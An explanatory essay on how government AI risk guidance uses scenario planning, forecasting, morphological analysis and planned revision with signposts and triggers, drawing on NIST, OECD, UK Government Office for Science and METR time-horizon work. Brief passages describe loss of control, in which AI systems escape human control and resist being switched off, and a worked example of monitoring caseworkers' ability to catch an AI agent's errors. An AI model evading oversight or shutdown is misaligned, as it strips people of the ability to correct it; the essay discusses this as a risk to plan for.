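# Scenario planning and regular revision of risk categories in government AI guidance

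## How government guidance deals with AI risks that have not yet appeared

Governments and standards bodies publish guidance on which AI risks to consider and how to manage them. Some guidance is voluntary, and some helps organisations comply with a law. Most of it contains a risk taxonomy, an organised list of risk categories with definitions. AI changes faster than officials normally rewrite such documents, so these bodies now write scenarios, each a coherent description of one plausible future, to think about risks that nobody has met yet. They also revise their taxonomies at intervals, adding, redefining and sometimes dropping categories.

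### Who issues guidance and who uses it

Standards bodies produce some of the best-known guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and a later paper by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, adapted it to generative AI. China also has a national framework. Regulators explain how to comply with particular laws. Government science offices provide advice, such as the UK Government Office for Science, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet and whose AI papers inform policy but do not set it. International organisations such as the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, write largely for governments.

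In November, NIST (2026) put a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems out for comment. NIST intends it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern such systems, and wants it to establish a common language that later standards and practice guides can build on.

The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a post summarising a longer foresight report, lists ten risks and matches some of them with actions. One risk is opacity. Many AI systems are black boxes, so people struggle to find out why a system did harm and to correct it. The corresponding action is to require developers to disclose how they built and tested their models, especially for high-risk uses. For race dynamics, in which companies and countries put speed ahead of safety, the action is for governments to agree on global safety standards. Sophisticated cyber threats, the first risk on the list, have no action of their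 own. The eighth risk is governments' inability to keep up with technological change, which makes slow guidance itself a risk.

### Current, emerging and long-term risks

A current risk is one that is already doing harm, such as phishing messages written with AI. An emerging risk is new or growing, and the evidence for it is still thin. A long-term risk would come mainly from AI systems more capable than those in use when the guidance is written. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 paper from the Government Office for Science, considered the extreme version, an existential threat from future systems. It found too little evidence to rule out such a threat, but reported that many experts thought it highly unlikely, since a system would have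 to outpace the safeguards, gain control over critical systems and stop people from switching it off.

These labels describe the state of the evidence at a given time, and they change as the evidence does. In 2023 the same paper treated autonomous agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, as a capability still to come. AutoGPT, the best-known example, frequently got stuck in a loop. About three years later, NIST's draft of November 2026 included a separate index of attacks on agentic systems.

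Some categories also cover both current and future risks. The OECD presents concentration of power as a current risk because a few companies in a few countries dominate AI development, and says it could lead to mass surveillance and authoritarian rule. The Government Office for Science expected future risks to include familiar ones (disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, biased decisions) on a larger scale. Drafters therefore have to decide both which categories to list and which possible future developments each definition covers.

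### Forecasts, scenarios and taxonomies

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, by when and with what confidence, so anyone can check it afterwards. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a researcher now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, checked a forecast seven weeks after making it. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted how long a software task the best AI system would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The median guess was a task that takes a human engineer 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, a new model was already estimated at roughly 12 hours. The estimate was very noisy, but Cotra still judged the forecast much too conservative.

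Government scientists are wary of relying on forecasts alone. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the Government Office for Science objected that quantitative forecasts often draw on narrow pools of expertise and can omit important factors, such as what people might achieve by combining AI systems, or how law and public acceptance affect uptake. The experts it consulted gave estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), so an average of their answers would not help an official write policy.

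A scenario describes a possible future without claiming that it will happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) gives civil servants a standard method for building scenarios. They choose two critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose course nobody knows, and cross them to make a grid. In the guide's example, one axis runs from open nations to closed ones, and the other from a UK that leads in innovation to one that follows. Officials describe the world in each of the four corners, and these descriptions form a scenario set. They then ask how a policy would fare in each scenario, which is called policy stress-testing, and look for versions of the policy that would work in all four. The Office's own AI scenarios for 2030 use more than two factors but follow the same principle.

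Cotra's forecast soon turned out to be wrong, but a scenario that never happens has not failed, because it was not a prediction. Scenarios therefore have to be judged by their effect on the people who use them, which is much harder to observe than whether a forecast came true.

Scenarios draw partly on horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change. The Government Office for Science describes these signs as "weak signals" that start as background noise and may become part of a pattern when someone connects them with other information. Its working definition of horizon scanning extends beyond the current parliamentary term, which is further ahead than most ministries usually look.

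A taxonomy names risks and sets the boundaries between them, but it need not include estimates of how likely they are. It still has a large practical effect, because organisations often assess their AI systems by working down the list and can easily miss a risk that has no category.

### How scenarios and revision work together

Most risk categories come from recorded incidents, which drafters group under a heading once there are enough similar cases. A harm that has not happened yet leaves no such record, but officials can use scenarios to identify it. Suppose they take the scenario in the British grid in which nations are closed and the UK follows. They describe hospitals that depend on foreign AI models, and then a diplomatic quarrel in which the supplier's government cuts off access. If the taxonomy has no category for the sudden withdrawal of a model, the officials have found a gap.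 They can propose a definition and an action, perhaps a requirement to keep a fallback system.

A risk category proposed in a scenario workshop remains an idea in a report until drafters revise the guidance. They then decide whether the category is well enough supported to ask thousands of organisations to act on it. At later revisions, they can merge it with another category or remove it if the danger has passed or never appeared. Removal deserves more attention than it usually gets, because scenario writers can always come up with more possible harms, and a taxonomy that only grew would make the serious ones hard to find.

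### Why guidance goes out of date

Government guidance describes AI as it was when drafting stopped, while the systems it governs keep changing. This affects even careful papers such as *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which drew on evidence gathered between April and September 2023 and warned that any list of opportunities would "date quickly". It reported that the leading models could not check their own work, most had no access to up-to-date information, and agents could not get far without human oversight. Little of this description fits the systems of late 2026. The paper's reasoning about where risk comes from has lasted far better than its list of what AI could do.

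Officials also start with less information than developers. The Government Office for Science pointed out that developers may know roughly what their next models will do, while outsiders have to work it out with limited evaluation tools, little information about training data and no agreement on how to measure progress. Drafting guidance then takes more time because it involves consultations and clearances. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2023 framework in December 2026, almost four years after the original. The vocabulary had changed by then, and the new draft is a framework for "SI", or super intelligence.

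### Task time horizon as a measure of change

AI progress during such an interval can be partly measured. The best-known measure is the task time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the organisation's standing account of the method. METR starts from more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. The AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. Finally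 METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than *h*. Two numbers fix the whole curve, so the 80% figure is not a fully separate measurement, as one of the method's main authors conceded in a note on its limitations from METR (2026).

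The measure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project.

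Single figures are also imprecise. The note from METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Few of METR's tasks are still hard enough to test the best models. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), these models solved almost all of even the enlarged set, and METR later marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

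The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. With that reservation, the trend can be used to time revisions of guidance. According to the METR note, horizons double every six to seven months over the long run. At that pace, they would grow roughly 100- to 200-fold between NIST's first framework and the draft of its successor.

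AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, vary by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks. METR's newest tests, presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. Results inside companies are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data from OpenAI's *Research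 acceleration* (2026) with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, and found the extrapolated ones 33 times longer at 80% success.

Even a perfect time horizon would measure capability, not risk. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) warned that nobody knew how the rise in capability corresponded to real-world impact. Risk also depends on who has access to a system, what they use it for and what safeguards surround it. A 50% success rate that would be useless to a hospital may be enough for a fraudster who can retry freely. Some harms hardly depend on the time horizon. The OECD's example of misaligned objectives is a system that screens job applications and repeats the discrimination in past hiring data, which takes no long chain of actions. A rising time horizon is a reason to reread the guidance, but it does not show which risk category to add.

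### What the evidence has to answer

Officials have adopted scenario planning and regular revision largely because both sound sensible. It is fair to ask whether scenarios improve the judgement of the people who work through them or mainly make a vivid story feel likely, and whether revised taxonomies catch new risks in time. A government body can revise its categories on schedule and still add each new one only in the version that follows the harm.

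Frequent revision also creates work for drafters and for the organisations that follow the guidance. Drafters have to consult, and the public had less than six weeks to comment on NIST's November taxonomy. Organisations that built their controls around the old categories have to map them onto the new ones, retrain staff and explain to auditors why last year's assessment no longer matches this year's. A large company can pay people to do that. Drafters cannot tell from the speed of AI development how often a small company or a town council can do it before it stops following the guidance.

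## The theory behind scenarios and planned revision

Officials who write AI guidance cannot list every possible outcome, and experts disagree widely about how likely the listed ones are. Planners call this deep uncertainty. A car insurer, by contrast, cannot tell which drivers will crash but has good figures for how often crashes happen and what they cost. Under deep uncertainty, officials cannot rely on the textbook way of choosing a policy, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and take the policy with the highest total. The total means little if the list is incomplete, and two competent officials who use different probabilities can recommend opposite policies.

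Scenario planners prepare decision-makers for several futures at once, while theorists of revision try to make decisions easier to correct later. The two traditions developed largely separately, although each group needs the other's work. Scenarios do not show planners when to act, and people who plan a revision need some idea of what might change.

### The case for scenarios

The American strategist Herman Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He wanted to counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of planning for 2000 as if it would resemble 1965, even among people who know it will not. Writing out a sequence of events forces analysts to deal with details they can avoid in an abstract discussion. Usually no particular set of details seems worth the trouble, so they study none. Kahn thought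 it was better to work through even a few arbitrary cases. Invented cases can also partly make up for a shortage of real ones.

Critics complained that scenarios could mislead by straying too far from reality. Kahn replied that nobody can be certain a scenario departs from a reality that has not happened yet, and that critics should challenge particular scenarios rather than the method. His reply is incomplete. He wanted scenarios to be plausible, but also insisted that history keeps producing events that most observers would have found implausible, so an official has no firm test for rejecting a bad scenario.

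Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail at the large shifts, when a company most needs warning. Wack proposed separating what is uncertain from the consequences that past events have already settled, which he called "predetermined elements". For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later.

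Shell's planners took several attempts to put this into practice. In France, they combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's policy on oil imports, into four scenarios that did not help anyone make decisions. Top management found a later set of four, written for the whole company, no more useful. The planners then asked what each oil-exporting country would do in its own interest. Some countries had large reserves and others could make good use of a large oil income at home, but none had both advantages. The countries able to pump much more oil therefore had little reason to do so, and a supply squeeze looked almost certain at some point.

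In September 1972 the planners presented scenarios built around that squeeze, and others meant to show how much luck it would take for business as usual to continue. One of these required three "miracles": huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the planners had assumed.

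Shell's experience is the best-known success story in scenario planning, but Wack told it with some frustration. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard, and the embargo convinced the remaining doubters. Wack concluded that scenarios do nothing unless they change how managers see the world. He was also a participant in the story, and there is no comparison with a similar company that did the same research on oil exporters without writing scenarios, so much of the credit may belong to the research.

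### From two axes to many factors

The grid that the Government Office for Science teaches civil servants has the same form as Shell's French exercise. In a typical workshop, participants list the factors that could affect a policy, score each for importance and uncertainty, and keep two that score highly on both. A group can build the grid in a day and remember the result. But the group drops every other factor or attaches it to one of the corners without much thought. The axes may also be related. If innovation in the UK depends on open borders, it is hard to write an honest scenario for the corner that combines closed nations with a leading UK.

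General morphological analysis can handle more factors. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it from the 1940s, and Tom Ritchey and others at Sweden's defence research agency later computerized it. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes the steps. The group names the factors that matter and lists the values each could take. It then checks whether each pair of values could exist together and discards every combination that contains an impossible pair.

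A small AI example has three factors:

- **Capability.** Progress stalls, continues steadily, or surges because AI systems do most AI research.
- **Access.** Developers keep the best models closed, or anyone can download them.
- **Rules.** Governments sign a treaty that bans the release of the best models, apply separate national rules, or have no binding rules.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Open access contradicts a treaty that bans release, which removes three. A treaty is also implausible if progress has stalled, because governments would have little reason to accept its costs, and that removes one more. Suppose the group also judges that a developer whose AI does its research would never give that system away. Striking out a surge with open access removes another two and leaves 12. The group then picks a few that differ from one another in at least two factors:

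| Scenario | Capability | Access | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stalls | Open | None |
| B | Steady | Open | National |
| C | Surges | Closed | None |
| D | Steady | Closed | Treaty |

Guidance that places every duty on the original developer might work in scenario D but would fail in scenario A, where thousands of organisations run modified copies that no developer controls.

With three factors, the group has 21 pairs to check and only 18 combinations, so the method saves no labour. It saves labour on larger problems, because *n* factors with *v* values each give *vⁿ* combinations but only *v²n(n − 1)/2* pairs. Ritchey's later overview, also called *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), gives the example of seven factors with six values each. These produce 279,936 combinations, too many to examine one by one, but only 756 pairs, which a patient group can check. Ritchey reports that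 checking pairs can remove 90% or even 99% of the combinations. The Swedish agency used the method to rethink the country's bomb shelters after the Cold War, with ten factors and more than 500,000 combinations.

Some pairs contradict each other by definition, such as open access and a ban on release, while others, such as a treaty during a stall, are merely improbable. Participants may also want to strike out a combination because they find it unacceptable, but Ritchey insists that they first settle what is possible. This order is hard to keep to in practice. The Brussels think tank CFG, which built a set of advanced-AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025 by the same method that the UK government used, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded some as irrelevant to policy, including futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale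 misuse. It did this because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and considered misuse more useful to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. The reasoning is open and understandable, but a reader of the finished set could easily conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

Whenever a group rejects a combination as improbable, it is also making a small forecast. In the example above, the claim that no developer would release a system capable of AI research is a guess about corporate behaviour. If the guess is wrong, the group has excluded the scenario it most needed to consider. Morphological analysis at least leaves a record of the guess, so others can dispute it.

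### Why timing is hard

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the basic difficulty of controlling a technology. While the technology is young, a government could change its course cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, summarises Collingridge's recommendation that decision-makers who cannot foresee side effects should choose policies they can correct, monitor the effects extensively and stay flexible.

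The American legal scholar Gary Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. Legislators tend to write rules as though technology will stand still. Legislatures, regulators and courts have also become slower to change existing rules.

Slowness is only part of the problem, and Collingridge's dilemma explains why writing rules earlier can go wrong. A regulator who wrote detailed rules in 2023 to address AI agents getting stuck in loops would have acted promptly, but on a defect that soon mattered much less. Acting early helps only if the regulator can also change the rule as knowledge improves.

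### Planned adaptation and its rarity

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen describe an approach they call planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and systematically gathers new evidence for that review. Both parts are necessary, because a regulator can otherwise change a rule without learning whether the old one worked, or produce excellent studies that never affect the rule. The US highway safety agency, for example, published a series of evaluations of its rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

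McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for real examples of planned adaptation in US federal regulation, mainly in health, safety and the environment. They assembled 32 initiatives that supposedly involved reviewing existing rules. They first excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiatives had been carried out or had substantively changed a rule. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises of reviews every two, three or five years. After further exclusions, five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutritional standards for people and for animals.

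The search was informal, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of how common the practice is. It is still a low number, given that Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered agencies to review old rules. Only Bush's initiative produced a public account of the results.

The air pollution programme was the most developed of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards every five years. The agency often ran late, and some reviews began only after lawsuits, but for particulate matter (soot, dust and other fine particles) the reviews changed what the agency measured. Early rules dealt with visible smoke. Studies then linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the EPA moved to particles below 10 micrometres and later to those below 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform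 the reviews. McCray and colleagues consider this an important advantage of a fixed review date, since few people will fund research on a question that the government has closed.

Regulators had reasons to avoid planned revision. Companies may not take a rule seriously if the agency might soon relax it. An agency that changes its mind can look weak, and reviewing old rules uses money and staff that it needs for new ones. Even groups that disliked a rule seldom pressed for its review, perhaps because companies prefer a poor rule they can plan around to a better one that keeps changing. In the cases where McCray and colleagues traced the origin of planned adaptation, someone outside the agency had imposed or proposed it. All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. Planned adaptation has since attracted interest for newer technologies,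 and IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a conference that considered it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Signposts and triggers

A fixed review date does not adjust to how fast the world is changing. In 1993, James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed starting from a plan's assumptions instead. In their method, assumption-based planning, planners identify the assumptions essential to an existing plan and choose a signpost for each, an observable sign that the assumption is failing. Later writers added the trigger, a preset value of the signpost at which an agreed action begins.

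Scenarios help planners find the assumptions behind a policy. In robust decision making, an approach associated with Robert Lempert of RAND, analysts use a computer to test candidate policies against many possible futures and look for those that work across them. Haasnoot and colleagues connect such tests to a sequence of decisions. They call the point at which a policy stops meeting its objectives a tipping point, and the time until then its "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios. Planners draw the policies available after each tipping point as branching routes, like those on a metro map, and try to avoid early choices that close off good routes.

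Their test case was water management in the Netherlands. They estimated that current policy for the country's largest lake would be adequate for about 30 years, and that modest improvements would add another ten. After that, the government could cope with a rising sea by letting the lake rise too, or by building very large pumps. The pumps would keep the lake at its present level, which would rule out storing extra fresh water in it for droughts. The authors used expert judgement and many simplifications, and presented the exercise as a first tentative test. Better proof is hard to get because, as Dewar warns in a passage they quote, even watching one plan for years proves little without "a competing parallel plan".

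The same steps work for AI guidance. Suppose a government allows public bodies to use AI agents to decide benefit claims, as long as a caseworker checks each decision. Any figures in this example are invented.

1. **Assumption.** Caseworkers catch most of the agent's serious errors. The government decides that the safeguard has failed if they catch fewer than 80%.
2. **Signpost.** Every quarter, auditors plant known errors in the files and count how many the caseworkers find.
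3. **Lead time.** Revising the guidance and retraining staff takes 12 months.
4. **Trend.** The catch rate is falling by 0.75 percentage points a month as the agent's explanations grow longer and more fluent.
5. **Trigger.** The government must start early enough to finish before the rate reaches 80%, so the trigger is 80 + (12 × 0.75) = 89%.
6. **Response.** At 89%, officials begin work on a rule that requires a second reviewer for large claims.

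The lead time matters as much as the threshold, because a government that waited until the catch rate fell to 80% would leave a failed safeguard in place for a year. Sample size also matters. With 100 planted errors and a true catch rate of 89%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 83% and 95%, a margin equal to roughly eight months of decline in either direction. With 400 planted errors, the margin halves.

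### How signposts fail, and the replies

A signpost is useless if what it measures is no longer related to the risk. CFG, for instance, defines powerful open models partly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁷ operations. This is easy to check if developers disclose their figures, but they keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The caseworkers' test has a similar flaw, because auditors plant the errors they can imagine and the agent may make others. Managers rewarded for a high catch rate may also train staff to spot the planted errors.

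One reply, drawn from the history of particulate standards, is to review the measure as well as its threshold. Planners can also watch several signposts. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes signposts that track outside conditions from those that track how well a policy is working. Outside conditions tend to give earlier warning. The Dutch monitor global sea level partly because its trend is clearer than the trend on their own coast. Performance measures are slower but more convincing to the officials who must act. For the benefits office, the catch rate measures performance, while the length of task that agents can complete alone is an outside condition. If task length rises sharply and the catch rate stays flat, auditors have good reason to check whether their planted errors have become too easy.

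The harder objection is that change can come too fast for a trigger to give warning. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. Dutch planners have decades to respond to rising seas, but a benefits office might replace its AI model over a weekend and see the catch rate drop from 92% to 75% between two quarterly tests, passing the trigger and the point of failure at the same time. A higher trigger would not help much in that case, and it would cause more false alarms in ordinary years.

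It is better to shorten the response time. If officials draft the second-reviewer rule and consult on it beforehand, they might bring it into force in three months, and the trigger could then fall to about 82%. Scenarios help officials decide which responses to prepare. For irreversible harms, even three months may be too long, and the only protection is a precaution taken before any signal arrives, such as requiring two reviewers for the gravest decisions from the start. The government then pays for protection against a danger that may never come. In aviation, standing teams investigate each accident so that the same fault does not cause another. That is sensible when a society can survive the first accident, but it offers little protection against loss of control over AI.

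Someone also has to act when the trigger comes. The Dutch planners' criteria include whether a signal will convince the people responsible and fit the way their institutions make decisions. Some of those consulted in the Netherlands saw little need for a warning system, since the government already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. The American record is more discouraging. The EPA sometimes needed a court order to begin even though the law set a deadline, and no court would enforce a trigger in voluntary AI guidance.

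## Experiments on whether scenarios improve judgement

Officials act on a warning only if they believe it, and Pierre Wack argued that scenarios change what managers believe. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this by giving scenarios to some people and not to others, or by questioning the same people before and after a workshop. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all of them with students. More experiments have been done since. Scenarios clearly change people's judgements, but in some of the experiments they made those judgements worse.

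### Confidence

People are usually too sure of their estimates. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the answer tends to fall outside it far more often than 10% of the time. Advocates of scenarios hope to correct this overconfidence by showing people how differently things could turn out.

*Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reported evidence that scenario planning works. MBA students estimated figures that bore on a strategic question they had chosen, such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker argued that a good story makes an unusual outcome feel likelier than it is, and that this error offsets the overconfidence that makes people's ranges too narrow. The study had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them to think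 again.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 psychology undergraduates read two scenarios, one or, in the control group, none. The students then forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario raised their confidence, and students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

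These results may conflict less than they seem to. Kuhn and Sniezek recorded how confident people felt separately from how wide a range they gave, and the number and type of scenarios also affected the ranges. Someone who has thought harder about a question can give a wider range and still feel surer of it. So officials' confidence after a scenario workshop is poor evidence that the workshop helped them.

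Scenarios can also distort judgement when people read them in contrasting sets, which is how governments nearly always publish them. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product sales or a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. Seeing a second, opposite scenario made their forecasts for the original scenario more extreme and made them more confident in those forecasts, even though the second scenario described a different future and should have made no difference.

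### Accuracy

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students 20 weeks of past sales for each of six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. Two of the three groups also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. The researchers had generated the sales figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast.

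Forecasts by students without scenarios were off by 16.9 units on average. Those by students with mildly worded scenarios were off by 24.3, and those by students with strongly worded ones by 23.4. This is about 40% more error, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. A commercial forecasting program was off by 10.7. The students seem to have favoured whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other, and so mistaken a chance rise in one week's sales for a trend when an optimistic scenario supported it. The scenarios also did not reduce overconfidence. In all three groups, the students' stated confidence implied that sales had a standard deviation of about five or six units, but the true figure was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest.

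Sales in the test had no trend and the stories contained no information about the following week, so any student who relied on them was bound to do worse. Officials who write AI guidance have fewer past figures and face real shifts, but they could make the same mistake. An official who has just read about a serious AI incident may take the gloomiest scenario in a set as confirmed.

A much larger experiment measured accuracy against real events. For *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 volunteers for a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the first year, they randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and draw decision trees,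 while probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

Scenario training improved accuracy, though probability training improved it more. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. For people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The gains are small for a single forecast, but the training took only 45 minutes and its effects lasted through a tournament year. In the second year the team kept probability training and dropped the scenario course. The scenario course also warned against incoherent probabilities, which made it partly a statistics lesson, so its modest gains can't be assumed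 for an ordinary scenario workshop. The questions also stayed open for only about 100 days on average, and few risk categories appear or vanish in that time.

### Decisions

Scenario planners can fairly object that they never promised better forecasts. They promised better decisions, and here the experiments are kinder to them.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, which weakens the second result.

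In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues had people recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the range of possible conditions. This was apparently because it paid more attention to the worst cases. A robust strategy usually gives up some benefit in ordinary years, so whether the scenario group chose better depends on how likely the bad years were, though most people would give up some benefit to avoid an irreversible harm.

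Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working, which is much of what revising guidance involves. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to change strategy partway through to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. Government teams whose guidance has been successful may be similarly reluctant to revise it.

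Phadnis and colleagues ran the study closest to real policy work, holding day-long workshops at a US state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency. The participants were company executives, government planners and other specialists, and they knew the agencies would use their advice. In the morning, each group discussed one scenario and judged possible investments under that scenario. After lunch, the groups compared results across all the scenarios.

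Average confidence hardly moved. At the port it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, although about 70% of individual judgements changed. Experts who started out certain changed their minds about half as often as the average. The direction of change depended on the scenario. Of the port judgements that shifted during the morning, 47% became more favourable overall, but the share was 63% for investments that suited the group's scenario. An expert who studies a single scenario therefore comes to favour whatever would work in it, which is a good reason never to give a drafting team only one.

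At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Their options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% of answers to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants guidance that officials can revise. But the questionnaire identified the more flexible options, so some experts may have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear, and there was no control group to test for this. The statistical analysis also treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which exaggerates the certainty of the result.

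None of these experiments concerned AI policy, used scenarios written by an AI model, or measured whether a regulator's guidance improved. Apart from the forecasting tournament, they relied on short tasks, often with students, whereas a drafting team works for months under pressure from ministers and companies. For a fairer test, a government could give a scenario workshop to a randomly chosen half of its drafting teams, then ask outside reviewers who did not know which teams had attended to look for missing risks in the drafts. This still would not measure how much harm the guidance prevented. The European Environment Agency noted that a shortage of research on the influence of scenario planning had left little guidance on how to get policymakers to use the results. It reviewed 52 studies to help fill the gap.

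### Why detailed stories mislead

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed event more probable than a simpler event that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times higher, although a break following an invasion cannot be more likely than a break with or without one.

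They broke the rule that the probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of A alone, because it equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. A scenario with four steps, each 70% likely once the previous one has happened, has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Many readers would find that scenario more convincing than its last step stated alone. Scenario writers add detail to make officials care about a possible future, but each added detail makes that future less likely.

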